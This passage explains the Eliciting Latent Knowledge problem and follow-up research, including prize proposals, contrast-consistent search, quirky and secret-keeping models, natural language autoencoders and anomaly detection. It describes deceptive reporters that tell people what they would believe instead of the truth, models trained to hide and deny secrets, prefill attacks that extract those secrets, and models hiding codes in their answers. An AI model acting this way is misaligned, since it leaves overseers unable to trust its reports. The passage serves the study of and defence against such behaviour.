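One reply in the Alignment Research Center's comment thread admitted that this counterexample is less obvious than the earlier ones. If each helper is as capable as the model itself, the reporter doesn't have enough compute to simulate a person assisted by a team of them. It can only make its best guess at what such a person would conclude, and an honest reporter might do better by using what the predictor already knows.

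If imitative generalization worked perfectly, it would give people the best model that gradient descent could have found. But that model may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they would still need a reporter to use it.

The argument makes the problem independent of all three schemes, because the human simulator improves along with the humans. Whatever people learn, a reporter can answer as people with that knowledge would, and fail on questions just beyond it. People therefore have a reason to work on the problem whether they expect debate to work or think it is hopeless. The step about debate and amplification is the most open to challenge, since it depends on gradient descent learning some things much more efficiently than AI-assisted people can, and the case for this is mostly intuitive.

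### The statement without the vault

An appendix restates the problem without cameras or diamonds. It starts from an ordinary training setup, which Christiano and colleagues call the unaligned benchmark. This consists of a model architecture *M*, a loss function ℒ that training tries to make small, and an optimization algorithm that finds good settings for the model. To solve ELK, a researcher must supply two things:

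1. A modified architecture *M*⁺ that takes the same inputs and gives the same outputs as *M*, and can then also answer a question *Q* in natural language.
2. A modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation.

The trained model must run in about the same time as the benchmark and have a similar loss when nobody asks it anything. When asked a question *Q*, it must not give an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another answer *A*′.

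A solution only has to prevent a model from giving a worse answer when it has a better one. The model may answer wrongly if it has no better answer, and it may give either answer when the question is unclear.

Readers disagreed about how well the problem stands on its own. One commenter in the Alignment Research Center's thread found it unusually well motivated from a mainstream machine learning viewpoint. Ben Pace, who had recommended the work when it appeared, later wrote that he had become much more confused about what ELK meant. He thought newcomers should first read Christiano's account of the earlier schemes, which explains how the problem arose. The problem statement may still be logically independent of those schemes.

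### When a model counts as knowing

The statement depends heavily on the word "know", for which Christiano and colleagues offer informal criteria. Suppose somebody asks whether anyone has tampered with the camera, and the model answers no when the right answer is yes. The case that it knew better is strong if all of these hold:

1. The question is plainly about something in the world, here the tampering, and has the same clear meaning in the training examples.
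2. The two answers are very different.
3. Tampering has visible effects that people roughly understand, such as a camera that goes on showing a diamond after a thief has taken it.
4. The model understands how people talk about tampering, and would answer correctly where people could check, if that lowered its loss.
5. Tampering matters to the model's main task, because the best forecast of the footage depends on whether it happens.
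6. Something in the model's computation reliably tracks tampering, and the model makes better forecasts because of it.
7. The same thing helped on this occasion. The forecast of an untouched diamond scored well because the tampering happened, and would have scored badly otherwise.

The list of seven conditions helps people judge whether a proposed counterexample is fair. It isn't meant as a definition. Nobody knows how to test most of the conditions in an arbitrary network, and a model could conceivably meet all seven and still not seem to have known.

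### Questions with plain answers

The problem covers only "narrow" questions, whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. Cotra explained in the Alignment Research Center's comments that the means can be as mysterious as one likes, provided the outcome is simple. If a robber steals the diamond using technology beyond human understanding, the model must report that the diamond is gone but doesn't have to explain the technology.

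Christiano and colleagues test the boundary with odd cases. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. The model may describe this as chance, since people have no better explanation of such choices. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France and Bob says Paris, but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers it. Saying that he answered Paris because he learned it at school would be plainly wrong. In the third, people believe that an invisible miasma causes flu, and a poisoner makes ten guests at a party ill. The model doesn't have to explain germs, but it shouldn't attribute the poisoning to miasma.

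"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that narrow answers may be enough to use a powerful AI safely, because the AI could keep people safe and leave the hard questions about values for later. A person would choose which possible version of themselves a day from now to trust with further decisions. That version would choose another, and so on, until a much wiser successor judged what the AI should do. Each choice would require only ordinary facts, such as whether someone had eaten or been hurt.

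This plan has a problem that narrow questions cannot solve. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. Nothing plainly bad happens on any day in between. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing this person with the people they would have become after watching other advertisements. If nearly all of those people care little for paperclips, the AI should disregard the one who is devoted to them.

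Wei Dai asked in the Alignment Research Center's thread why this would not also discard a friend's good argument. The reply conceded that it would discard anything that significantly changed a person's values unless the person had specifically wanted it. People who can't tell helpful arguments from manipulation would need some other protection.

### What the statement leaves out

Christiano and colleagues list familiar topics in alignment theory that they are not trying to settle:

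- how complex or incoherent human values are
- what incentives powerful optimizers have
- what "agency" means, or "corrigibility", the willingness of an AI to accept correction
- how to build milder forms of optimization, or stop a measure from failing once an AI optimizes it
- how to design an AI that reasons well about philosophy
- how to specify counterfactuals or choose a decision theory
- how to define honesty, or what it means to understand a model

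Christiano and colleagues expect some of the omitted issues to return, but think it will be easier to say what a solution should look like once a concrete case needs one. Counterfactuals return in the same document, because comparing advertisements requires the AI to describe what would have happened after choices that nobody made. The researchers accept that this may remain an open problem even if someone solves narrow ELK. Omitting these issues makes the problem easier to start on, but also means that a solution would be only one part of a larger plan.

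### One round of the builder–breaker game

They describe their method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it goes wrong. One person can play both parts. The training method described earlier lost the first round to the human simulator. A later round concerns a penalty on computation time:

1. The builder makes the reporter pay for the time it uses. Training now minimises the loss on the answers plus λ times the computation time, where λ sets the size of the penalty. With perfect labels, the two reporters answer equally well and the faster one wins. The builder expects this to be the direct translator, which looks up what the predictor has already worked out, while the human simulator has to reason through a whole human picture of the world.
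2. The breaker imagines a predictor with 10¹³ nodes. Translating even a simple answer may mean consulting many of them, whereas the human simulator's work depends only on the size of the human net.
3. The builder replies that inference in the human net can be extremely hard. Someone who sees an encrypted message, for instance, has little hope of working out the original. A human simulator that keeps trying can use up any amount of time, while the direct translator can reuse the predictor's finished inferences.
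4. The breaker answers that the training questions may not be that hard. Some very hard ones, including the encrypted message, may defeat the predictor as well, and then the direct translator gains nothing from them.

Some invented figures show why the size of the predictor matters in step 2. Suppose the human simulator needs 10¹⁰ operations per question, and the direct translator uses one operation for every hundred nodes in the predictor. If the predictor has 10¹¹ nodes, the translator needs 10⁹ operations, a tenth as many as the simulator. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator needs 10¹¹ operations, ten times as many as the simulator.

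To win the round, the builder would need training questions that require very hard inference, that the predictor has already solved, and that a reporter can answer with the least computation by translating. Christiano and colleagues didn't know how to produce such questions but couldn't rule them out. They found this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones and left the idea for further work.

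The builder wins the game by proposing a training method that no one can break despite trying hard, which would then be ready to test in practice. The breaker wins by finding a case that defeats every method anyone can think of and also weakens the feeling that the problem ought to have a solution. If the case defeats only the latest proposal, the builder has to think of another.

Neither ending is a proof, since people judge whether a story is plausible and whether an answer was clearly bad. Abram Demski suggests in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the players should treat the game as a joint effort. A good breaker looks for the counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible, and turns to small technical faults only when the overall plan seems sound. Demski also lets the builder argue that a failure is too improbable to matter, as long as the builder states the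 assumption explicitly. If a plan needs at least one head from ten coin tosses, the breaker can reasonably object that all ten might land tails, which happens about once in a thousand tries, but the same objection would be silly if the plan used billions of coins.

### The objection that real models are messier

Neither neural networks nor people reason by running one large Bayes net. A reader in the Alignment Research Center's thread asked why anyone should accept a Bayes net as a model of human thought. Xu replied that he and his colleagues didn't believe people think this way, and that they used the model because it makes clear what an honest reporter should do. Cotra added that a world where people do think in Bayes nets is possible, and a method that works in the worst case should work there too.

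Christiano and colleagues also worked through an example precise enough to write as a short program. It is set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that move or flicker. A direct translator needs the exact cell pattern for each kind of object, while a human simulator needs only people's rules of thumb about how objects behave. As the objects get bigger, the patterns grow faster than the rules of thumb, so penalising either complexity or computation time can favour the human simulator.

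The example answers the complaint that the counterexamples are too vague to check, but it gives little evidence of how likely the human simulator is in a real network. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" identifies no way for messiness to make honesty easier to train, though one may still exist. It also allows that a method that fails on a simple network with 10⁹ parameters might work on a messy one until it had 10¹², because most of the messy network's parameters would be doing something else. A developer would badly want to know at which of these sizes a method would fail, which can't be determined from these thought experiments.

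### The objection that knowledge has no definition

Christiano and colleagues don't expect a formal definition of eliciting latent knowledge until somebody solves the problem. They argue that the proposals so far fail in ways nobody would dispute, so a definition wouldn't change how any of them is judged. In their view, having to argue about whether a model really knew something would be a sign of progress.

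This works well for rejecting proposals, since people can recognize a clear failure without a definition, but less well for accepting them. If the builder produced a method with no clear failures, nobody could state exactly what it guaranteed, and the claim of success would depend on how hard people had looked for a counterexample.

Charlie Steiner raised a related worry about relying on human judgement. He pointed out in the Alignment Research Center's thread that what counts as "the same diamond" depends partly on how people model the world. A planner searching for highly rated plans may tend towards cases where those judgements stop making sense. Christiano and colleagues have a partial answer. They think something has already gone wrong by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and well, so an overseer could reject every plan whose outcome is unclear. But the overseer would have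 to notice the uncertainty, and a planner searching for high ratings will favour plans where the overseer misses it.

### The objection that the worst case may never come

Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that training a reporter on easy questions might simply work, which is one of two common reasons for optimism. The other is that developers could use only weaker AIs, whose work people can check with tools such as debate, and get those AIs to help solve the rest. They reply that nobody they have spoken to is content to leave the problem unsolved if it turns out to be real. Leaving it unsolved would mean trusting an AI's plans without being able to find out whether a factory it was building would make weapons to kill everyone. They also think experimenters can use a clear account of how methods could fail to decide what to measure, even if no method ever passes.

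Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten that many of the objections to proposals would strike readers as speculative or nitpicky. Alex Turner, commenting on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* as TurnTrout, thought the builder/breaker game could do harm. In his experience, players treat each speculative danger as settled and abandon promising proposals for ever stranger ones. His example was a network that has already learned about the world and is then rewarded for approaching diamonds. The reward might strengthen its concept of a diamond or its concept of the training process, depending on details that experiments could investigate. The second possibility is a reason to run the experiment, but players tend to conclude that the method is hopeless.

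Demski answered that running the experiment is a legitimate move for the builder. Turner accepted that he had been criticising how he had seen people play the game. They still disagreed about what an experiment would prove, because Demski doubted that results from today's networks would carry over to far more capable ones. Christiano and colleagues share this doubt, and it is their best argument for working on the worst case. But the doubt also makes their approach hard to correct, since someone who discounts evidence from current models has little besides intuition for telling a likely failure from an unlikely one.

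"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives much less strict advice for an emergency in which someone is handed a powerful AI with little time to prepare. It suggests training many reporters in different ways and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that gives a disturbing answer no human would have given is probably not a human simulator, so its answer deserves attention even when the others give different answers. This stops working if the training rewards reporters for being alarming or merely different from one another.

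### Ontology identification and learned optimizers

Most of the document deals with only part of ELK. Christiano and colleagues use "ontology identification" for the case where the predictor does inference in a single model of the world and the difficulty is matching that model to the human one. They group most other hard cases under learned optimizers, trained models that search for plans or learn new models while they run.

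Partway through a forecast, the predictor might train a small network to simulate the objects in a room more quickly. That network would have latent knowledge too, and the reporter would need a second, inner reporter to extract it. The outer reporter might build this inner reporter by a method that solves ELK, or it might use plain gradient descent and get one that outputs what a human would believe. The second method is simpler and produces equally good answers in training, so the original problem would recur inside the model, where the developers can't choose the training method.

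They had only preliminary ideas for dealing with this. People might use imitative generalization to find the inner network and then train a reporter for it. The reporter might have to supply evidence that its answer came from a sound procedure. A good enough solution to the outer problem might also work for the inner one unchanged, though they thought this unlikely for the methods they had so far.

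They worked on ontology identification first because it seemed to be the base case. Someone who doesn't know how to get an honest reporter for a simple predictor can't say what the inner learning process ought to do. They were wary of research that assumes away either ontology identification or learned optimizers to concentrate on the other. The two are loose families of counterexamples with no clear line between them, so such research could miss a key difficulty. They also thought it very hard to tell, before they had a clear picture of ontology identification, whether their ideas for learned optimizers would work or what other hard cases remained, so they were very unsure whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty. They thought their practical measures might well handle ontology identification in real systems but would almost certainly fail for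 models large enough to contain learned optimizers.

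## Proposals and experiments on eliciting latent knowledge, 2022–2026

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center began offering money for ways to train an honest reporter. The terms in *Prizes for ELK proposals* followed the builder–breaker game. An entrant had to describe a training method that survived every published counterexample, or argue that the counterexamples depended on something impossible. A method that forced the breaker to come up with something new would earn $5,000. The top prize of $50,000 was for an approach ARC had not considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants did not have to train a model or solve the whole problem.

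According to *ELK prize results* by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Sam Marks received $20,000, the largest award listed in ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which forecasters had given a 31 per cent chance of being awarded in Metaculus' *Will an Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize of $50,000 be awarded?* (2022).

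Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC admitted making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

### Rewarding reporters whose answers vary

If a thief hacks the camera and takes the diamond, the human simulator answers as if the diamond were safe, while the direct translator's answers change. Some entrants therefore proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers are hard to predict or when they change with the predictor's internal state.

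The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that gives random answers. The predictor's state reflects the hacking, and the reporter can use that state as a random seed, an arbitrary number that determines the result of a simulated dice roll. The reporter works out which worlds a person would consider possible after seeing the footage, uses the seed to pick one, and describes it. Its answers change with the predictor's state but are unrelated to what happened to the diamond.

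An example with invented numbers shows how the reward can favour the wrong reporter. Suppose undetectable hacking accounts for 1 per cent of cases where the footage looks normal, but people watching would put the chance at 10 per cent. The direct translator then reports a missing diamond 1 per cent of the time, and the random reporter does so 10 per cent of the time. The direct translator's answers average 0.08 bits of entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, and the random reporter's average 0.47, so the reward favours the random reporter. The training labels don't distinguish the two reporters either, because they cover cases where people are certain what happened, which leaves the random reporter only one possible world to pick.

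An improved version rewards the reporter for answers that are useful to another AI. In its most common form, an auxiliary model reads the reporter's answers and tries to guess the predictor's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. Random answers should help little, at least if the auxiliary model has limited computing power. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants responded by allowing only short answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide its code in answers about things the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Whether somebody has tampered with the camera may be one of those things. ARC considered this an extra pessimistic assumption about the world, so these entries won prizes.

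### Other approaches and how they fail

Sam Marks won for proposing that a reporter's answers should change only slightly when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might raise a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera. The screen takes a second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe", so training could penalise the jump. Taylor and colleagues had applied a similar idea in 2016 to the moment before a system plugs itself into a virtual reality.

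The counterexample is a predictor that stores its conclusions as sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence barely changes the predictor's state but reverses the sentence's meaning, so an honest reporter's answers also change sharply.

The Alignment Research Center gave counterexamples to several other approaches:

| Proposed training method | Why it might produce honesty | Counterexample |
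|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into predictors of human behaviour | A human simulator contains a model of people | The reporter can contain that model in scrambled form, and unscrambling it is harder than learning about people from scratch |
| Penalise reporters for using many of the predictor's activations | An honest answer may need only a few facts from early in the computation | It can take fewer activations to tell what a person will believe than what is true |
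| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can recover the footage from it | Too little is left to work out what a person would see | The compression can simulate a person first and keep only that person's beliefs |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | Updating an honest reporter takes less change than making it dishonest | A predictor may acquire an entirely new way of representing the world, and a human simulator is the simpler addition |
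| Alter the predictor's state until the reporter changes one answer, then check its other answers | Only a real translation should have sensible consequences | The reporter can detect the alteration and invent answers that fit |
| Train on the judgements of increasingly careful people and extrapolate | The judgements approach the truth | The reporter can imitate a judge a little better than any in training, who can still be fooled |

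Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating what the predictor knows. The rules let entrants challenge that assumption, but written arguments could not show how often it is true of real networks.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for knowledge inside existing networks. They described ELK as a worst-case theoretical problem and their own version as an empirical one that people could work on with current models. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labels, so labellers' mistakes can't affect its results.

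It starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and makes two texts from it, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The language model reads both, and the researchers record its activations. They subtract the average activation for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves don't stand out. A probe, which is a small classifier that takes activations as input, then gives each text a probability of being true. Call these *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two terms:

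- Consistency: [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]²
- Confidence: min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could also meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is near zero. With *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. With both probabilities at 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25.

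Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that they chose each option equally often, averaged 67.2 per cent. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7 per cent. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had been trained on much of the test data. The CCS loss doesn't determine which of the CCS probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave higher accuracy.

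Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by putting incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models resisted this, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model seems to have represented the right answers internally even when it gave wrong ones. However, they noted that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the length of the prefix rather than the wrong answers in it.

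CCS tests whether people can get answers out of a model without labels. It replaces the vault's unanswerable questions with easy ones that human labellers could have checked, such as whether a film review is positive or which ending suits a story. Consistency also doesn't rule out the human simulator. Someone who wrongly believes the diamond is safe also believes that it isn't missing, so a probe that found this person's beliefs could still score perfectly on consistency.

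### Why consistency does not identify knowledge

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved that the difficulty extends well beyond people's beliefs. The Google DeepMind team included Rohin Shah, who had questioned Christiano about amplification in 2021.

A probe can get the best possible score by sorting questions into two groups by any rule. For example, a probe that only counts letters could set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and do the reverse for the others. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

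A second theorem covers probes that give less extreme probabilities. Given any probe and any sorting of the questions, one can replace each probability *p* with 1 − *p* wherever the probe and the sorting disagree. The new probe follows the sorting and has exactly the same loss, provided the confidence term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, some on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On these prompts, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The other two methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. CCS's results varied with the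 probe's random starting point, and many of its probes identified the added word perfectly.

Another test added a character called Alice, who gave a random opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, the prompt included an explanation that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half the CCS probes then matched her wrong answers about companies, although the other two methods mostly stayed accurate.

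Farquhar and colleagues doubted one possible defence, that a model contains so few truth-like features that people could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from tracking what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. They conceded that their probes might not have found Alice's beliefs at all. In the film-review test, a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

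This experiment comes closer to the central difficulty of ELK because the training objective doesn't distinguish the truth from somebody's opinion. The researchers made the problem easier by inserting the opinion themselves and using questions with known answers. That matters less for a negative result, since a method that confuses Alice's opinion with the truth about a film review is unlikely to do better in the vault. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tried to repair CCS, also traced the weakness to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after removing the difference between "Yes" and "No".

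### Quirky models

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name is "Bob". In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 31 + 24 = 65 and reject 31 + 24 = 55. The researchers, from the AI group EleutherAI and the University of Washington, trained 96 of these models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets.

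They then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The model's output matched the correct answer for Alice but not for Bob, so a probe could learn to track either one during training. This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the dishonest option copies the model's output rather than a person's beliefs.

Mallen and colleagues scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gets 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe recovered:

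recovered share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best method, an ordinary supervised probe on pairs of "true" and "false" completions, recovered 89 per cent of the gap when it moved from Alice's prompts to Bob's. In a harder test, it trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and was tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. It scored 0.79 against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering about 75 per cent of the gap. CCS recovered 54 per cent, but only 15 per cent when it also trained on the prompts that nobody could have labelled, which was supposed to be the advantage of a method that needs no labels.

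This is the most encouraging early result. Probes on the middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the model's output didn't. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead, so the method depended on choosing the right layer.

The experiments with quirky models test two kinds of generalization that ELK requires, from easy questions to hard ones and from honest contexts to dishonest ones. They use sums, capital cities and similar facts in place of knowledge beyond human reach. The team had also taught each model the right answers through Alice. Mallen and colleagues explained that an experiment in a field where experts struggle would have no correct answers to score against. The translation was also easy. In ARC's counterexamples, a direct translator is far more complex than a human simulator, whereas here it was just a weighted sum of activations.

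*Inside-Out* (2025) proposed a way to measure knowledge in a model that nobody had trained to lie. It counts knowledge as hidden if some function of the model's internal state ranks possible answers more accurately than any function of its outputs. By this definition, it found strong signs of hidden knowledge. In extreme cases, a model internally ranked the right answer perfectly but almost never produced it, even over a very large number of attempts. The paper defines "knowing" more exactly than the original ELK statement did, but a researcher still needs the right answers to judge a ranking.

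### Secrets planted in models

By 2025 researchers were training models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built three kinds of such models. One gives hints about a secret word that it must never say. Another follows an encoded instruction that it refuses to reveal. A third gives advice suited to a man or a woman but, if asked, says it doesn't know the user's gender.

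The training data are 300 conversations full of hints about the secret word, which never appears in them. The gender model learned from 500 examples that it could answer well only by inferring the user's gender. After training, Cywiński and colleagues gave the output of various elicitation methods to a smaller language model, the auditor, which tried to guess the secret.

The most effective methods for all three kinds of model were attacks that didn't use the network's internals. In one, the auditor wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model continue. Methods that read activations also helped the auditor consistently, but less.

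These experiments reproduce the gap between the information a model uses and the information it reports. The gender model is particularly close to a reporter that denies a theft while the rest of the network acts on it. But the secret is a word, an instruction or a choice between two options, and the auditor knows in advance what kind of secret to look for. The models also learned to conceal their secrets in a short round of training, which perhaps changed little more than how they answer direct questions. A human simulator would be harder to catch by writing the start of its reply for it, because it has no separate honest answer ready.

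### Prize proposals tried on real models

Some recent methods resemble entries to the 2022 contest. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells a model during training how good the oversight is, across a range of levels, then asks it in use to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This is much like extrapolating from increasingly careful judges. The Alignment Research Center had considered labelling each judgement with its level of oversight, and expected the model to learn the process that produced the judgements. Because that process never produced an ideal evaluator, the model could behave badly when told to expect one.

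*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer plain questions about another model's activations, using tasks where researchers already know the answers. The trained models are nearly reporters in the ELK sense. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training can give these models blind spots for particular concepts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided the need for known answers. They train two copies of a language model at Anthropic. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction:

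loss = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's text and *AR*(*z*) is the reconstruction. On a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1, the pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This is almost the same as the prize proposal in which an auxiliary model guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. ARC's objection to that proposal applies here too, because the reward doesn't require the text to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the text readable by first training the verbalizer on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift.

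The researchers have some evidence that the readable meaning matters. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the text to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the verbalizer's descriptions also include false details, such as naming a king whom the original text never mentions. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of such errors does not fall with training.

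In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on knowledge that nobody had planted. They chose three facts that would help a model predict text but that chatbots rarely have to state: the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book written between 1700 and 1920, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for each fact in 32 wordings. The model saw either the text itself or only descriptions of four to eight activations from random places in it. It did better from the descriptions with almost every wording.

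Of these experiments, this one is the strongest candidate for having elicited latent knowledge in ARC's sense, because Qwen had learned the knowledge from prediction and couldn't readily report it. However, the verbalizer is itself a trained language model, so it might have inferred the author's native language from fragments of text in the activation, even if Qwen had not. The knowledge was also within the evaluators' reach by other means, since Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen when it simply read the text.

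All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved over the first 100 training steps, but with further training, accuracy on the period of a book declined while reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the verbalizer may drop facts useful to an auditor in favour of facts that help more with reconstruction. Imitative generalization could fail in a similar way, if the search leaves out notes about the diamond because they don't improve the predictions.

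The researchers reduced false claims by having another model reward statements it could verify and penalise ones it could refute. When they used this scoring throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, so they limited it to the last 50 steps.

### Answers that nobody had beforehand

In a few cases, researchers have learned something new from natural language autoencoders. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts translated into English alongside replies still in the original language. They could therefore confirm the discovery by reading the data.

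In some tests, the descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being evaluated, although it didn't say so. The researchers couldn't confirm this finding in the same way as the previous one, because nobody can observe what Claude believes, so they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. Signs of this belief were more common in test conversations than in real ones, and became less common when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

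Such a check works when people can tell which situations should produce the belief. In the vault example, they would need to know which plans involve tampering, but the problem arises with plans where they can't tell.

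## The Alignment Research Center restates its problem in mathematics, 2022–2026

While other researchers looked for latent knowledge in existing models, ARC pursued its favorite idea from its ELK report, which was also the one it was least able to describe. The idea concerns why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. A person expects that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will probably still be there after eleven. Both the direct translator and the human simulator can give answers that fit this expectation, but for different reasons. The predictor must contain something that keeps diamonds in place from one minute to the next, and the direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect it. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story about the footage that a person would find consistent.

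Christiano and colleagues thought of a reason as a way to verify a pattern without running the whole model on many inputs. Suppose one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a large weight connects them. That connection explains the pattern in one step. Training could then favour reporters whose consistency has a simpler reason, or a reason that lies in the predictor rather than the reporter. But they called the approach "pretty vague" and admitted they had no good answer to what a reason is.

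### Arguments weaker than proofs

A mathematical proof would count as a reason, but nobody expects to prove that the weights of a large network make diamonds stay where they are. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) looked for something weaker, like the good arguments mathematicians often have for a claim long before they have a proof.

Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random number between 1 and *N* is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*. If the primality of *x* is independent of the primality of *x* + 2, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln *N*)², so there should be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs up to *N*. This number grows without limit as *N* increases, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.

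The presumption of independence is the only step here that would not be valid in a proof. Someone who knows nothing about how *X* and *Y* are related estimates the average of *XY* by multiplying the average of *X* by the average of *Y*. A later argument can overturn the estimate. For example, the same reasoning predicts as many pairs of primes that differ by one as twin primes, but one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by only about 30 per cent.

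Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a program that could weigh such arguments, which they called a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and any set of arguments about it and returns a best guess, which it revises as it receives more arguments. Unlike a proof checker, it does not need a complete proof to give an answer. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, and repeating an argument should not change its estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six. In 2024, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* explored another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

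This was a clear advance on the ELK report because a reason now had a definite role as an input to a program, and anyone who proposed such a program could check it against the six properties. But two of the properties, including the presumption of independence, were still informal.

### Flagging the right answer for the wrong reason

In the same month, November 2022, Christiano explained how such arguments might solve ELK, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. The plan for the vault has three steps:

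1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera because it is safe.
2. Find an explanation, π, of why the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in those cases.
3. When a new plan also leads to a safe-looking diamond, check whether π still accounts for the forecast. If it doesn't, treat the plan as suspect.

Suppose the explanation π is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but π no longer applies because the arrangement wasn't stable. Christiano argued that π would fail even if the fake were a perfect replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance left the arrangement unchanged only because someone had engineered it to.

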